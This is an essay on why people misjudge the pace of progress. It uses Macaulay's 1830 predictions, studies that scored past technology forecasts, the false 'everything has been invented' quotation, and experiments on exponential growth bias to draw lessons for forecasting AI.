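# Why People Underestimate the Pace of Progress, and How AI Forecasts Can Correct for It

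## What it means to underestimate the pace of change

People make two opposite mistakes when predicting progress. Many expect the next few decades to look much like the present, then see medicine, schooling or machines change greatly within their own lifetimes. Others expect a new invention to transform daily life within a few years, but it takes fifty. Both mistakes are far older than computers, and both affect how people now judge what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, how soon anyone will use it, and what will change as a result.

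An early account of the first error appears in Thomas Babington Macaulay's *Southey's Colloquies on Society* (1830), a hostile review of a book by Robert Southey, Britain's Poet Laureate. Southey's book, published in 1829, was a series of imaginary conversations with the ghost of Sir Thomas More. Southey held that the English had been happier in More's time, the early sixteenth century, than in his own, and that the country appeared to be heading for ruin. Macaulay, an essayist and politician, first disputed the history. He argued that the parish poor now ate wheaten bread where labourers had once been glad of barley, and that people lived longer, which they could hardly do if their bodily condition were getting steadily worse. He was then puzzled that in every age everybody knows things have improved up to now, yet "nobody seems to reckon on any improvement during the next generation".

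Macaulay attributed this to habit. He wrote that to almost everyone, the conditions they grew up with seem to be "the necessary state of things". People had told him that five per cent was the natural rate of interest and twelve the natural number of a jury. His best example was the national debt, which Jonathan Swift thought ruinous at fifty million pounds and the pamphleteer Junius at a hundred and forty million. The statesmen of 1783 despaired at two hundred and forty million. Each generation thought the latest figure would ruin the country. Yet Macaulay reckoned that if the borrowing had stopped in 1783, the country's growth since then would have let it pay off that debt several times over, and with lighter taxes.

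Macaulay also imagined someone describing the England of 1830 to the Parliament that met in a panic after the financial crash of 1720. The government's yearly revenue would equal the entire debt that frightened the members. London would have twice the people and half the death rate. Coaches would run from London to York in twenty-four hours, ships would sail without wind, and men would be starting to ride without horses. Macaulay thought the members would have believed this about as much as they believed *Gulliver's Travels*, though all of it would have been true. They could have seen that it was not absurd, because the state already raised ten times what had supported the government of Elizabeth I, and three times what people in Cromwell's day had called intolerable. Macaulay was recommending what forecasters now call trend extrapolation, which means projecting a measured past rate of change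 into the future.

The test is less decisive than it looks. Nobody asked the Parliament of 1720, so Macaulay was guessing that its members would have disbelieved him, and he chose the items on his list already knowing how they had turned out. The members had also just watched a speculative mania collapse, so disbelieving people who promised marvels would have served them well that year. But disbelief doesn't help tell true promises from false ones, and only the comparison with past revenue does.

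Even there Macaulay could be careless. He wrote that England's population had grown tenfold and its wealth a hundredfold. The growth rates in Stephen Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022), compounded from the 1500s to 1830, give roughly a sixfold rise in population and a thirteenfold rise in real output. Inflation, which exaggerates growth measured in pounds, may explain some of the gap in the wealth figures. But a forecaster who had projected Macaulay's hundredfold growth forward would have been badly wrong.

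### Macaulay's picture of 1930

Under cover of the words "We prophesy nothing", Macaulay sketched Britain a century ahead. That makes it possible to mark his work.

Macaulay predicted a population of fifty million for "these islands". The Registrar-General (1931), the official in charge of population statistics for England and Wales, estimated 48.8 million for Great Britain and Ireland in mid-1930, up from 24.0 million at the census of 1831, so Macaulay was about 2 per cent too high. Without most of Ireland, which had left the United Kingdom by then, the total was 46.0 million, according to Vision of Britain's *1931 Census of England and Wales, General Report, Table 7*. England and Wales almost tripled, from 13.9 million to 39.8 million, while Ireland fell from 7.8 million to 4.2 million. All of Ireland's loss came after the census of 1841, which was followed by the famine. Doubling each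 country's 1831 population would have given an accurate total, but far too few people in England and Wales and far too many in Ireland.

On living standards, Macaulay said only that people would be "better fed, clad, and lodged", without saying by how much. Broadberry's growth rates imply that output per head about doubled between 1830 and 1929, so he was right about the direction, though the average doesn't show how the gain was spread. He was wrong about where the growth would come from. He imagined cultivation as rich as a flower-garden on the summits of Ben Nevis and Helvellyn, which are still bare. On Broadberry's figures, farming shrank from 23.5 per cent of the British labour force in 1841 to 7.6 per cent of employment in 1930.

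The most impressive of his predictions here is that every house would have machines "constructed on principles yet undiscovered". Michael Faraday demonstrated electromagnetic induction, the principle behind the electric generator, in 1831, the year after the review came out. But the prediction was much too fast about "every house". In 1932 only 32 per cent of British households had electric wiring, as Alice Naylor notes in *The fully wired home and the modern consumer*. The share with electric machines was probably even lower, since some wired houses had little more than lamps.

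Macaulay was clearly wrong about transport, predicting "no highways but railroads, no travelling but by steam". In the quarter to September 1930, 1,056,214 private motor cars were licensed in Great Britain, about one for every forty-two people, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1931), the official report of Parliament. A year earlier there were 2.2 million motor vehicles of all kinds, including 329,794 goods vehicles, according to Commercial Motor's *M. of T. Licence Returns* (1930). Buses, trams and similar vehicles numbered 63,769, according to another answer in Hansard (1930). Macaulay had allowed for inventions based on unknown principles in the home, but he assumed people would travel by the newest machine he knew, the steam locomotive.

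So he predicted amounts better than kinds of technology. A few predictions from one man's paragraph are too little to establish a rule, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Population and income reflect millions of separate decisions, so they seldom change suddenly, while the kind of engine people will travel behind can depend on a single invention that nobody has made yet.

### Capability, adoption and effect

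The electric house also shows that "how fast will things change?" is too vague, because it combines three questions whose answers can differ by decades.

*Capability* is what a technology can do when someone tries to use it well. *Adoption* is how many people or organisations use it, and how much. *Effect* is what changes in output, learning, health or daily life because they use it. By the 1880s electricity could light a private house, and a few rich men such as Lord Armstrong had it installed. Half a century later, two-thirds of households still had no wiring. Wiring alone did not change much of the daily housework. Naylor writes that electric heating in the 1930s cost too much for most people to warm a whole home, and that many families kept using coal fires, which someone, usually the housewife, had to lay, light and keep going. A forecaster in 1885 who saw that electric light worked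 and concluded that homes would soon be different would have been wrong by decades.

The same gap shows up in a whole economy. Between 1700 and 1870, the period of the Industrial Revolution, British output per head grew by only 0.48 per cent a year, which Broadberry calls "not particularly fast". Steam engines and spinning machines had astonishing capabilities, but they took generations to have a large effect on the average income.

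What AI can do, whether people use it, and what effect it has are separate things to predict, though they are easy to confuse. For example, showing that a program can teach a child algebra is weak evidence that a generation will know more algebra, because that also depends on whether schools use the program.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Much of the difficulty in forecasting amounts comes from *exponential growth*, which is growth by a constant percentage per period. Because that percentage applies to a larger total each period, the increases keep growing. The quantity doubles at a regular interval, called the *doubling time*. If *g* is small, a quantity growing *g* per cent a year doubles in roughly 70/*g* years.

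A quantity of 100 that grows by 7 per cent a year gains 7 in the first year. Someone who expects the same gain every year would predict 170 after ten years and 380 after forty. The true figures are about 197 and 1,497. The linear estimate is fairly close after ten years, but after forty it is only about a quarter of the true figure. Experiments on compound growth have tested how people handle such calculations.

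Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" has come to mean "very fast". The population of Great Britain and Ireland grew by an average of 0.7 per cent a year between 1831 and 1930. Hardly anyone would notice that from one year to the next, but it doubled the number of people. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times as high a century later, which is two or three doublings. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, this takes average growth of only 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, even though the prediction sounds extravagant.

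A forecast based on percentage growth can still be wrong, because the rate may be wrong or may not last. The population of these islands rose by 15 per cent between 1821 and 1831. Had that pace held, about 97 million people would have lived there in 1931, twice the real number. Macaulay's forecast of fifty million was good partly because he assumed that growth would slow. Around 1850, the Scottish geologist Hugh Miller estimated in *The Half-Century* that Great Britain's population had grown by 150 per cent in fifty years and would reach fifty million by the century's end if that rate continued. The census of 1901 counted 37.0 million. Most of Miller's error came from starting with too high a rate. His estimate implies growth of more than 1.8 per cent a year, but the Registrar-General's figures show about 1.3 per cent from 1821 to 1851. The lower rate would have led him to about 40 million.

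### What makes a forecast scorable

In December 1930, as the Depression deepened, the Chatham Record in North Carolina reprinted Macaulay's pages to encourage its readers, under the headline *Cheer up! Our best times are still ahead of us!* (1930). No event could have refuted the headline, because any later improvement would confirm it, and however bad things got before then, the best times could still be ahead. Macaulay's general claim is also somewhat hard to refute. He wrote that a single breaker may recede but the tide is coming in, and he set no limit on how long a setback might last.

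A *scorable forecast* is one that a stranger could later mark right or wrong without asking its author what it meant. It needs a date, a measure and a probability. Macaulay's "fifty million people on these islands in 1930" has a date and a measure but no probability. His "better fed" has only the date, so a critic and an admirer could argue about it for ever. From "There is a 70 per cent chance that at least half of British households will have electric wiring by the end of 1940", a reader can tell what would count as success and how sure the forecaster is. A forecaster who writes only "might" could mean anything from a 5 per cent chance to a 90 per cent chance.

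A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. An event given a 10 per cent chance should still happen one time in ten. Over ten independent forecasts of 10 per cent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 65 per cent, so even a careful forecaster should expect to seem wrong now and then. A set of forecasts can be checked for *calibration*, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events they call 10 per cent likely will happen.

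A surprising event is still evidence about whose forecasts are better. If one forecaster gave it a 10 per cent chance and another gave it 50, its happening favours the second by five to one. It counts far more heavily against someone who gave it one chance in a thousand. The calculation above, however, holds only for unrelated events. Ten forecasts about AI may all depend on whether the same few methods keep improving. If so, they will tend to fail together, and ten surprises may be little more evidence than one.

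Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone can be perfectly calibrated by giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall rate at which the events happen. A good forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

Measured this way, Macaulay's complaint about his contemporaries is a hypothesis, because he didn't count how many people in 1830 expected improvement. Miller, twenty years later, expected too much growth. Macaulay himself, who thought his contemporaries were blind to progress, predicted a monopoly for the steam railway that it never had. A person today can just as easily underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will grow while expecting AI to change schools or laboratories sooner than it will. Whether people underestimate progress therefore has no single answer, and it is more useful to ask when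 they expect too little, when they expect too much, and why.

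## How often past forecasts were too slow or too fast

One way to test Macaulay's complaint is to collect many old predictions and check how they turned out. If people mostly underestimate change, predictions that things would stay the same should have been wrong more often than predictions of change. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared the two and found no significant difference.

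Wise examined predictions that Americans had made in those fifty years about technology and its effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true by the time he wrote. This standard was generous, because it counted predictions that were still on their way even though all of them were more than thirty-five years old. Predictions that something would stay the same were wrong about as often as predictions that it would change, so always expecting more change, or always less, would not have helped much.

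Accuracy was also at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Eminent scientists have declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect if an effect depends on several things going as foreseen. Suppose a forecaster has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right about each of three things: what a machine will do, how many people will buy it, and how they will behave once they have it. The chance of getting all three right is only about 34 per cent.

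Wise could only score predictions that somebody had recorded, though, and people who assume that life will go on as before have little reason to write about it. Macaulay was complaining about those people, so Wise's study is better evidence about forecasters than about the public.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published the best-known list of technology forecasts, one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list after the century ended.

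Eight experts, working independently, gave each forecast a mark from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard. The panel gave its best marks to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to the home and the many uses of lasers. It gave some of its worst marks to human hibernation, for hours or months, and the use of nuclear explosives in mining.

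A score of 45 out of a hundred is hard to judge because, as Luke Muehlhauser (2017) points out in his study of old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, nobody polled other experts in 1967 on the same items. The forecasters' confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the great likelihood of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. That might mean only that they thought most items had good odds. But they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one on, or 83 per cent. If the second list was less likely than the first, they must have thought each of the hundred was more than 83 per cent likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

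This still doesn't show that forecasters in general expect too much, because the errors in a list of things that will happen by 2000 will nearly all be overestimates. If Kahn and Wiener had underestimated something, they would have left it off the list or put it among the less likely items, and Albright's panel assessed only the hundred items on the list.

### Why computing was the exception

Overall, 45 per cent of the forecasts were correct, but accuracy varied widely among the nine fields into which Albright sorted them. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other fields, which included aerospace, defence and health.

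Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and that both trends continued. Forecasters can extrapolate a steady trend. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, it falls by a factor of about 90,000 in thirty-three years, and the forecaster then only has to ask what people would do with computing that was almost free. Hibernation had no similar trend to extrapolate, because someone first had to discover how to do it. Albright adds that falling costs can keep a trend going, because cheaper equipment lets more people experiment with it, and some of them find further improvements.

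*How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, a later essay on failed forecasts, suggests other reasons. It argues that computing was useful to so many kinds of organisation that many had an incentive to pay to improve it. The industry also treated Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, as a target to meet. Much of the progress happened out of sight of consumers, who did not have to change their habits for chips to get faster.

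I would add that some of the computing forecasts were easy to satisfy, but the more serious problem is hindsight.

The forecast "pervasive business use of computers" gives no number to check. Albright also already knew in 2002 which trends had lasted. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) cited another fast-rising trend, the top speed of travel, which went from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 800 by 1958, with rockets far faster still. Airliners today fly about as fast as they did in 1970. A measured trend is a good start, but a forecaster also needs a reason to think it will continue.

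### The case that people expect too much

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, argued in *Megamistakes* (1989) that expecting too much is the more common error. He checked forecasts from the business press, corporate studies and books such as Kahn and Wiener's. Only about 20 per cent had proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. Schnaars found that most of the rest missed by a wide margin.

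The picture telephone is one of Schnaars's best examples of an overly optimistic forecast. AT&T showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964, and visitors were amazed. A 1969 study for the company expected three million of them in the United States by 1985, bringing in $5 billion. Hardly anybody bought one. People usually blamed the price, but in a passage reproduced in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, Schnaars argues that callers had little need to see each other during an ordinary call, and that when it did matter, a screen was a poor substitute for meeting in person. The forecasters were so taken with the technology that they didn't consider whether people would want it.

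In 1968, an executive correctly predicted that offices would want to send documents by fax, but was about two decades too early. Businesses were using about 4,000 fax machines at the time, and the executive expected sales to climb to 500,000 within a few years. The machines were expensive and very slow, however, and sales didn't reach almost 300,000 until 1987, after prices had dropped and performance had improved.

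Many of the other forecasts that Schnaars counted as failures in 1989 now look like those for the fax machine, which came true later than predicted. People make video calls on phones and laptops. They also check their bank accounts on a screen at home, though Schnaars thought most consumers had no strong desire to do so. How much credit the old forecasts deserve depends on their purpose. A company that builds a factory twenty years too early may go bankrupt, but someone who wants to know roughly what life will be like in fifty years can tolerate the delay.

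The 20 per cent also comes from forecasts about growth markets, which were Schnaars's interest, and few companies commission studies of markets they don't expect to develop. His figure is a good guide to how far to trust an enthusiast with a new product, but it doesn't measure how often people who expected a product to fail were wrong.

Schnaars made an exception for computers too. In 1962 John Mauchly, who helped invent an early electronic computer, predicted that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s. Schnaars thought such predictions would have been far too optimistic in almost any other industry. He attributed this to computing changing very fast but always in the same direction, while slower industries changed direction erratically.

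### Marking the futurists

A critic rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 per cent accurate after checking the list cited for an often-repeated figure of 86 per cent. The same critic gave 10 per cent to Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) and 3 per cent to the portion he marked of *Visions* (1997), by the physicist Michio Kaku. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he could not simply choose easy targets.

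Most of the failed forecasts he described were too fast. In 2001 Kurzweil expected medicine to be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year within ten years. American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year. In 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill thought there would be many space colonies by about 2010. But people who expect modest improvements seldom become famous, so famous futurists are probably bolder than most people who think about the future.

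A gap as wide as the one between 86 and 7 per cent also depends a good deal on how predictions are marked. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 per cent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, a standard that even a mostly wrong prediction could meet. Context can also change the mark. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein predicted that space travel would arrive well within half a century. He was discussing elderly people with weak hearts who would retire to the Moon, so in context this was a prediction of mass travel, and it failed. Out of context it seems excellent, because the first satellite went up eight years later and the first person in 1961.

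### Early, late or never

The studies so far mostly count hits and misses. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, also measured whether events came before or after their predicted dates. She reviewed sixteen documents with forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to spacecraft. Her team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and verified the outcomes of 435.

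A forecast counted as successful if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the predicted interval. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 could therefore arrive at any time from 1997 to 2003. By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts, or 35 per cent, succeeded. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Population forecasts succeeded most often, at 41 per cent, and economic forecasts least often, at 18 per cent. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time.

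Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late. But her comparison includes only the 236 forecasts, out of 423 in her statistical analysis, that had a date on which they came true. It leaves out the other 187, and an event that never happened, or hasn't happened yet, cannot have arrived sooner than predicted. Counting them would shift the overall result towards expecting too much. That would not show that forecasters were too optimistic about progress, because some of the forecasts concerned population, energy or natural resources, where a failed prediction may be good news.

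Almost all of the expert forecasts in the sample came from a report that RAND, an American research institute, published in 1964. Of the 58 expert forecasts in the analysis, 19 came true, on average about six years sooner than the experts had predicted. The other 39 have no recorded date of coming true, so the 19 alone don't show that experts are too cautious. The six-year average is also probably too high, because any of the 39 that still come true will do so late.

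Experts' forecasts succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for forecasts that extended trends in measured quantities. Mullins writes that every method beat guessing, but the experts scored below her figure of 21 per cent for random guesses. Her test showed only that this shortfall could have been due to chance. Some forecasts were impossible to score sensibly. For example, the RAND report predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942.

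Studies disagree on whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes a study by Fye and coworkers in which technology forecasts succeeded 38 to 39 per cent of the time up to ten years ahead, but only 14 per cent of the time beyond that. Mullins found almost no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years and forecasts of more than twenty. This is partly because she allowed an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year one. Open Philanthropy had also chosen the documents she studied partly for their analytical rigour, so their forecasts were probably better than the average long-range forecast.

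### Famous bad predictions

Most people know the history of forecasting from lists of experts who said that something would never work. These lists are almost worthless as evidence of how often people underestimate change, because the compilers choose predictions that turned out to be wrong. A list of two hundred wrong predictions doesn't show whether they came from four hundred predictions or forty thousand. It also leaves out skeptics who were right, such as anyone who said in 1967 that people would not be hibernating by 2000.

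Some of the quotations are also false. The most famous is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", which Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office, supposedly said in 1899.

The story seems to have started with one of his predecessors. In his report for 1843, Henry Ellsworth wrote that the yearly advance of the arts "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". He was marvelling at how much people were inventing, but out of context he sounds as if he thought invention was nearly over, and Time magazine later presented the remark that way. Conversable Economist's *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell, Former U.S. Commissioners of Patents* (2015) recounts that the same report asked Congress for more space and equipment and looked forward to progress with the telegraph, railways and medicine. When Ellsworth resigned in 1845, he gave private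 business as his reason.

O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found an 1883 story in the New York journal *The Electrician* about an unnamed patent examiner who had resigned some forty years earlier. He had decided that human inventiveness had reached its limit, and he took up portrait painting. The famous wording appears separately, as a joke, in the 1899 almanack of the British humour magazine *Punch*. In the joke, a publisher's office boy tells a visiting genius that no clerk is needed to examine patents because everything has been invented.

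After that the details kept changing. *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, a collection of dated examples, includes a 1920 children's sermon that dates the resignation letter to 1833. A newspaper in 1939 put the resignation in 1883, and another in 1957 put it in 1836. In a 1976 article, the head of the US Chamber of Commerce moved the story to 1899 and wrote that the director of the Patent Office had urged President McKinley to close the office.

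Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced the rest of the quotation's history. Samuel Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, saw the quotation in advertisements that the company TRW ran in 1985 and wrote to ask for its source. TRW referred him to two books. One, from 1981, told the story without a source or Duell's name. The other, from 1984, named Duell and cited the first book. Sass then read Duell's actual report for 1899, in which Duell noted that yearly patents had risen from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 and asked Congress to improve the patent system. Although Duell is the standard example of a man who could not imagine progress, he expected a great deal of it. A few years after the report, he said that "all previous advances in the various lines of invention will appear totally insignificant" beside those of the new century. TRW had published its own forecasts in 1966, and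 they were among those that Schnaars later checked.

### Four kinds of error

Forecasts can also be wrong about which technology people will use, not just how soon it will arrive. danwang.co's *Technological predictions* includes a 1938 prediction that a machine in the home would receive the newspaper by radio every morning. People now get the news at home on a screen, through the internet. Much like Macaulay's prediction about steam trains, the forecast was right about what the technology would do but wrong about the machine that would do it.

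Forecasters also miss some developments completely, and studies that score lists of predictions can't count these misses because there is no prediction to score. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell which developments nobody foresaw. Murray Leinster's story *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) has networked computers in people's homes, although people often say that nobody foresaw the home computer. But science-fiction writers have published so many ideas that a patient reader could probably find a precedent for almost anything, and a reader in 1946 had no way to tell which story to believe.

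*Futurism's Track Record* suggests that educated opinion usually underestimates what will become technically possible, while futurists judge that better but expect it too soon. Neither group is good at predicting social consequences or which products people will want. This is an impression from wide reading, not a count of forecasts, but it agrees with Wise on consequences and with Schnaars on products. It would also explain how Macaulay and Schnaars could both be right, since they were criticizing different groups.

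| Error | Forecast | What happened | How a marker would treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow | RAND's experts in 1964, on the events that later came true | The events came about six years early on average, as Mullins found | As a failure only if the event came well before its date |
| Too fast | Three million picture telephones in the United States by 1985 | Hardly anyone bought one, and video calls spread decades later on other devices | As a failure, even though the idea later succeeded |
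| Wrong kind of thing | Newspapers sent by radio to a machine in the home | People read the news on screens, through the internet | As right or wrong, depending on whether the purpose or the machine counts |
| Not foreseen at all | Long-range forecasts that took the Soviet Union's survival for granted | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 | Usually not at all, because nobody made a prediction to mark |

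## Projecting growth as a straight line

When people expect too little change, it is often because they see the first few values of something that grows by a steady percentage and assume it will keep rising by about as much as it did last time. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate compound growth *exponential growth bias*.

### What people do with a few early numbers

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias. In experiments of this kind, people see an index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and predict its value five years later if nothing stops its growth. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who adds the latest increase, 93, five more times gets 613.

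According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 per cent of the participants in 1975 gave estimates below half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

People's projections of exponential growth do curve upward, but far too little. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the typical answer with a formula. If the true series multiplies by e^b every year, people answer as if it multiplied by α × e^(βb), where β is the share of the growth rate they take into account and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw the series as numbers and 0.04 when they saw it as a graph.

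In the example above, b is 1. If α is also 1, people who saw the figures would project growth of 22 per cent a year instead of 172 per cent, and would expect about 400 after five years. People who saw a graph would expect about 180. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that when experimenters asked for predictions one year at a time, people used the same multiplier at every step. So people compounded, but at far too low a rate, and over a few steps that looks much like a straight line.

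People extrapolate shrinking quantities better than growing ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht series that shrank by a constant percentage, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which falls to 3 after five more years. Among those who had to predict the final value, the best quarter answered about correctly. They can't have been projecting a straight line, because subtracting the latest drop of 694 from 403 gives a negative number. The task also left less room for error, since the answer had to lie between zero and the last number shown. Still, the result suggests restating a growing quantity as its inverse. For example, instead of the rising price of petrol, one can look at how many litres a dollar buys.

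Wagenaar and Timmers found that people underestimate growth more when they see more data points. They showed 128 psychology students the same curves at three, five or seven points. For one curve, some students saw 3, 20 and 148, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The correct continuation was about 8,100. The formula that best fits the students' answers gives about 780 for those who saw three numbers and about 320 for those who saw seven. This is probably because people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more points are shown. It may be part of why people who live through rapid change fail to notice it, since someone who checks every month sees only small steps.

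Hamann's *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022) called the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and warned against citing research without checking it, which can carry errors forward for decades. The figures of 90 per cent and two-thirds therefore deserve little weight on their own, but economists have since found the same bias with different methods.

### When the growth is in money

The Dutch students had twenty or thirty seconds for each problem, and Timmers and Wagenaar told theirs to guess rather than calculate. Anyone might do badly under those rules. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, removed both limits. They invited members of a representative panel of American households to answer questions online, and 569 took part. Participants had a week, could use a calculator or ask a friend, and earned 80 cents for every answer within 10 per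 cent of the correct one.

One question asked, in effect, what $100 becomes after twenty periods at 10 per cent interest. The answer is $673. Someone who counts interest only on the original $100 gets $300, which is the straight line. Levy and Tasoff gave each participant an accuracy score, *a*, by assuming that the person sees one dollar at interest rate *i* growing over *T* periods to

(1 + *ai*)^*T* + (1 − *a*)*iT*.

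The formula gives true compound growth when *a* is 1 and the straight line 1 + *iT* when *a* is 0. A person whose *a* is 0.5 would expect the $100 to become about $365.

A third of the participants scored zero, which means their answers fitted a straight line. Only 4 per cent were fully accurate, and the median score was between 0.5 and 0.6. Education and age made no difference. Most participants understood interest, as about three-quarters knew that $100 at 4 per cent becomes $104 after one period, but they failed to apply it repeatedly.

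Levy and Tasoff then gave 185 of the participants a graph under each question that plotted the growth of $100 at the relevant rate, over as many periods as the participant chose. Participants could almost read the answers to the simpler questions off the graph, but it made no measurable difference. Levy and Tasoff suspect that people who would use such help were already using it. The 6 per cent who reported using an online calculator scored 0.84 on average.

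Faster growth makes the error much larger. Over twenty periods, a person who ignores compounding altogether underestimates the final value by 25 per cent at 5 per cent interest and by 55 per cent at 10 per cent.

Whether the bias changes what people do is harder to establish. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 in which people estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that implied. If someone said $1,200, the true annual rate was about 35 per cent rather than 20, because the borrower pays off the debt along the way and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. About 98 per cent of people gave too low a rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between them.

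That measure is a single unpaid question, and Levy and Tasoff point out that answering it takes several steps, so it may partly measure general difficulty with arithmetic. Their own score is less affected by this problem and gives a similar result. Among people of similar income, age and education, full accuracy was associated with 55 to 90 per cent more savings than full bias. Neither result proves that the bias causes low savings, because people who save a lot may learn about compound interest by saving.

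People also don't realize that they misjudge exponential growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports a paid experiment in which participants strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were. People who are confident in their estimates have little reason to check them with a calculator.

### The spring of 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists could test the bias on something everyone was following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when cases were doubling about every three days.

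In the first study, participants estimated how many cases the country had had on each of the previous five days. On average, their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, which flattened the curve into something close to a line. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals, at a time when President Trump was playing down the virus.

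In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, while the number of patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". This partly corrected their estimates. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of patients and the doubling time, and then predicted the total fifteen days ahead. Some estimated only the final figure. Others first estimated the total for every third day, and their final estimates were 173 per cent higher. In both studies, the people who got help were also more supportive of social distancing.

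Ryan and Evers (2021) found the same bias when they showed people graphs of real case counts and asked for predictions. About 77 per cent of the predictions were too low and 23 per cent too high.

The size of the bias also depends on how growth is described. An increase of 26 per cent a day is the same as doubling every three days. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) gave growth rates to 116 Swiss university students and doubling times to 111 others, and the bias was much smaller among those given doubling times. In an earlier paper, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, they found that people also underestimate the benefit of slowing growth. If cases double every three days, one case becomes 1,024 in 30 days. If they double every six days, it becomes 32. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of participants, depending on the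 wording, estimated a smaller benefit from slower growth than their own two forecasts implied.

Plotting growth on a logarithmic scale is another possible remedy. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they continued straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. Participants' forecasts improved with a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, so an exponential curve becomes a straight line. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, however, people underestimated growth on an ordinary scale but overestimated it on a logarithmic one, and many misread the small marks between the main values.

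The corrections can also produce bad forecasts, because the virus did not keep doubling every three days. The United States had recorded nearly 200,000 cases by the end of March 2020. Five more doublings would have brought the total to about 6 million by the middle of April, nearly ten times the 640,000 or so actually recorded. Adding the latest daily increase, about 25,000, fifteen times would have given a much closer forecast of just under 600,000. People had stayed at home, partly because they had heard where the doubling would lead, and a shortage of tests also held down the count.

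### One start, three curves

Suppose a quantity is 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. One forecaster adds the latest increase, 2, every year. Another doubles the number every year. A third expects an *S-curve*, which starts out like exponential growth, then slows and levels off near a ceiling. If the S-curve starts at 1, almost doubles each year at first and has a ceiling of 100, the usual formula is 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^−*t*), where *t* is the year.

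| Year | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling of 100 | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 8 | 16 | 72 | 256 |
| 10 | 20 | 91 | 1,024 |

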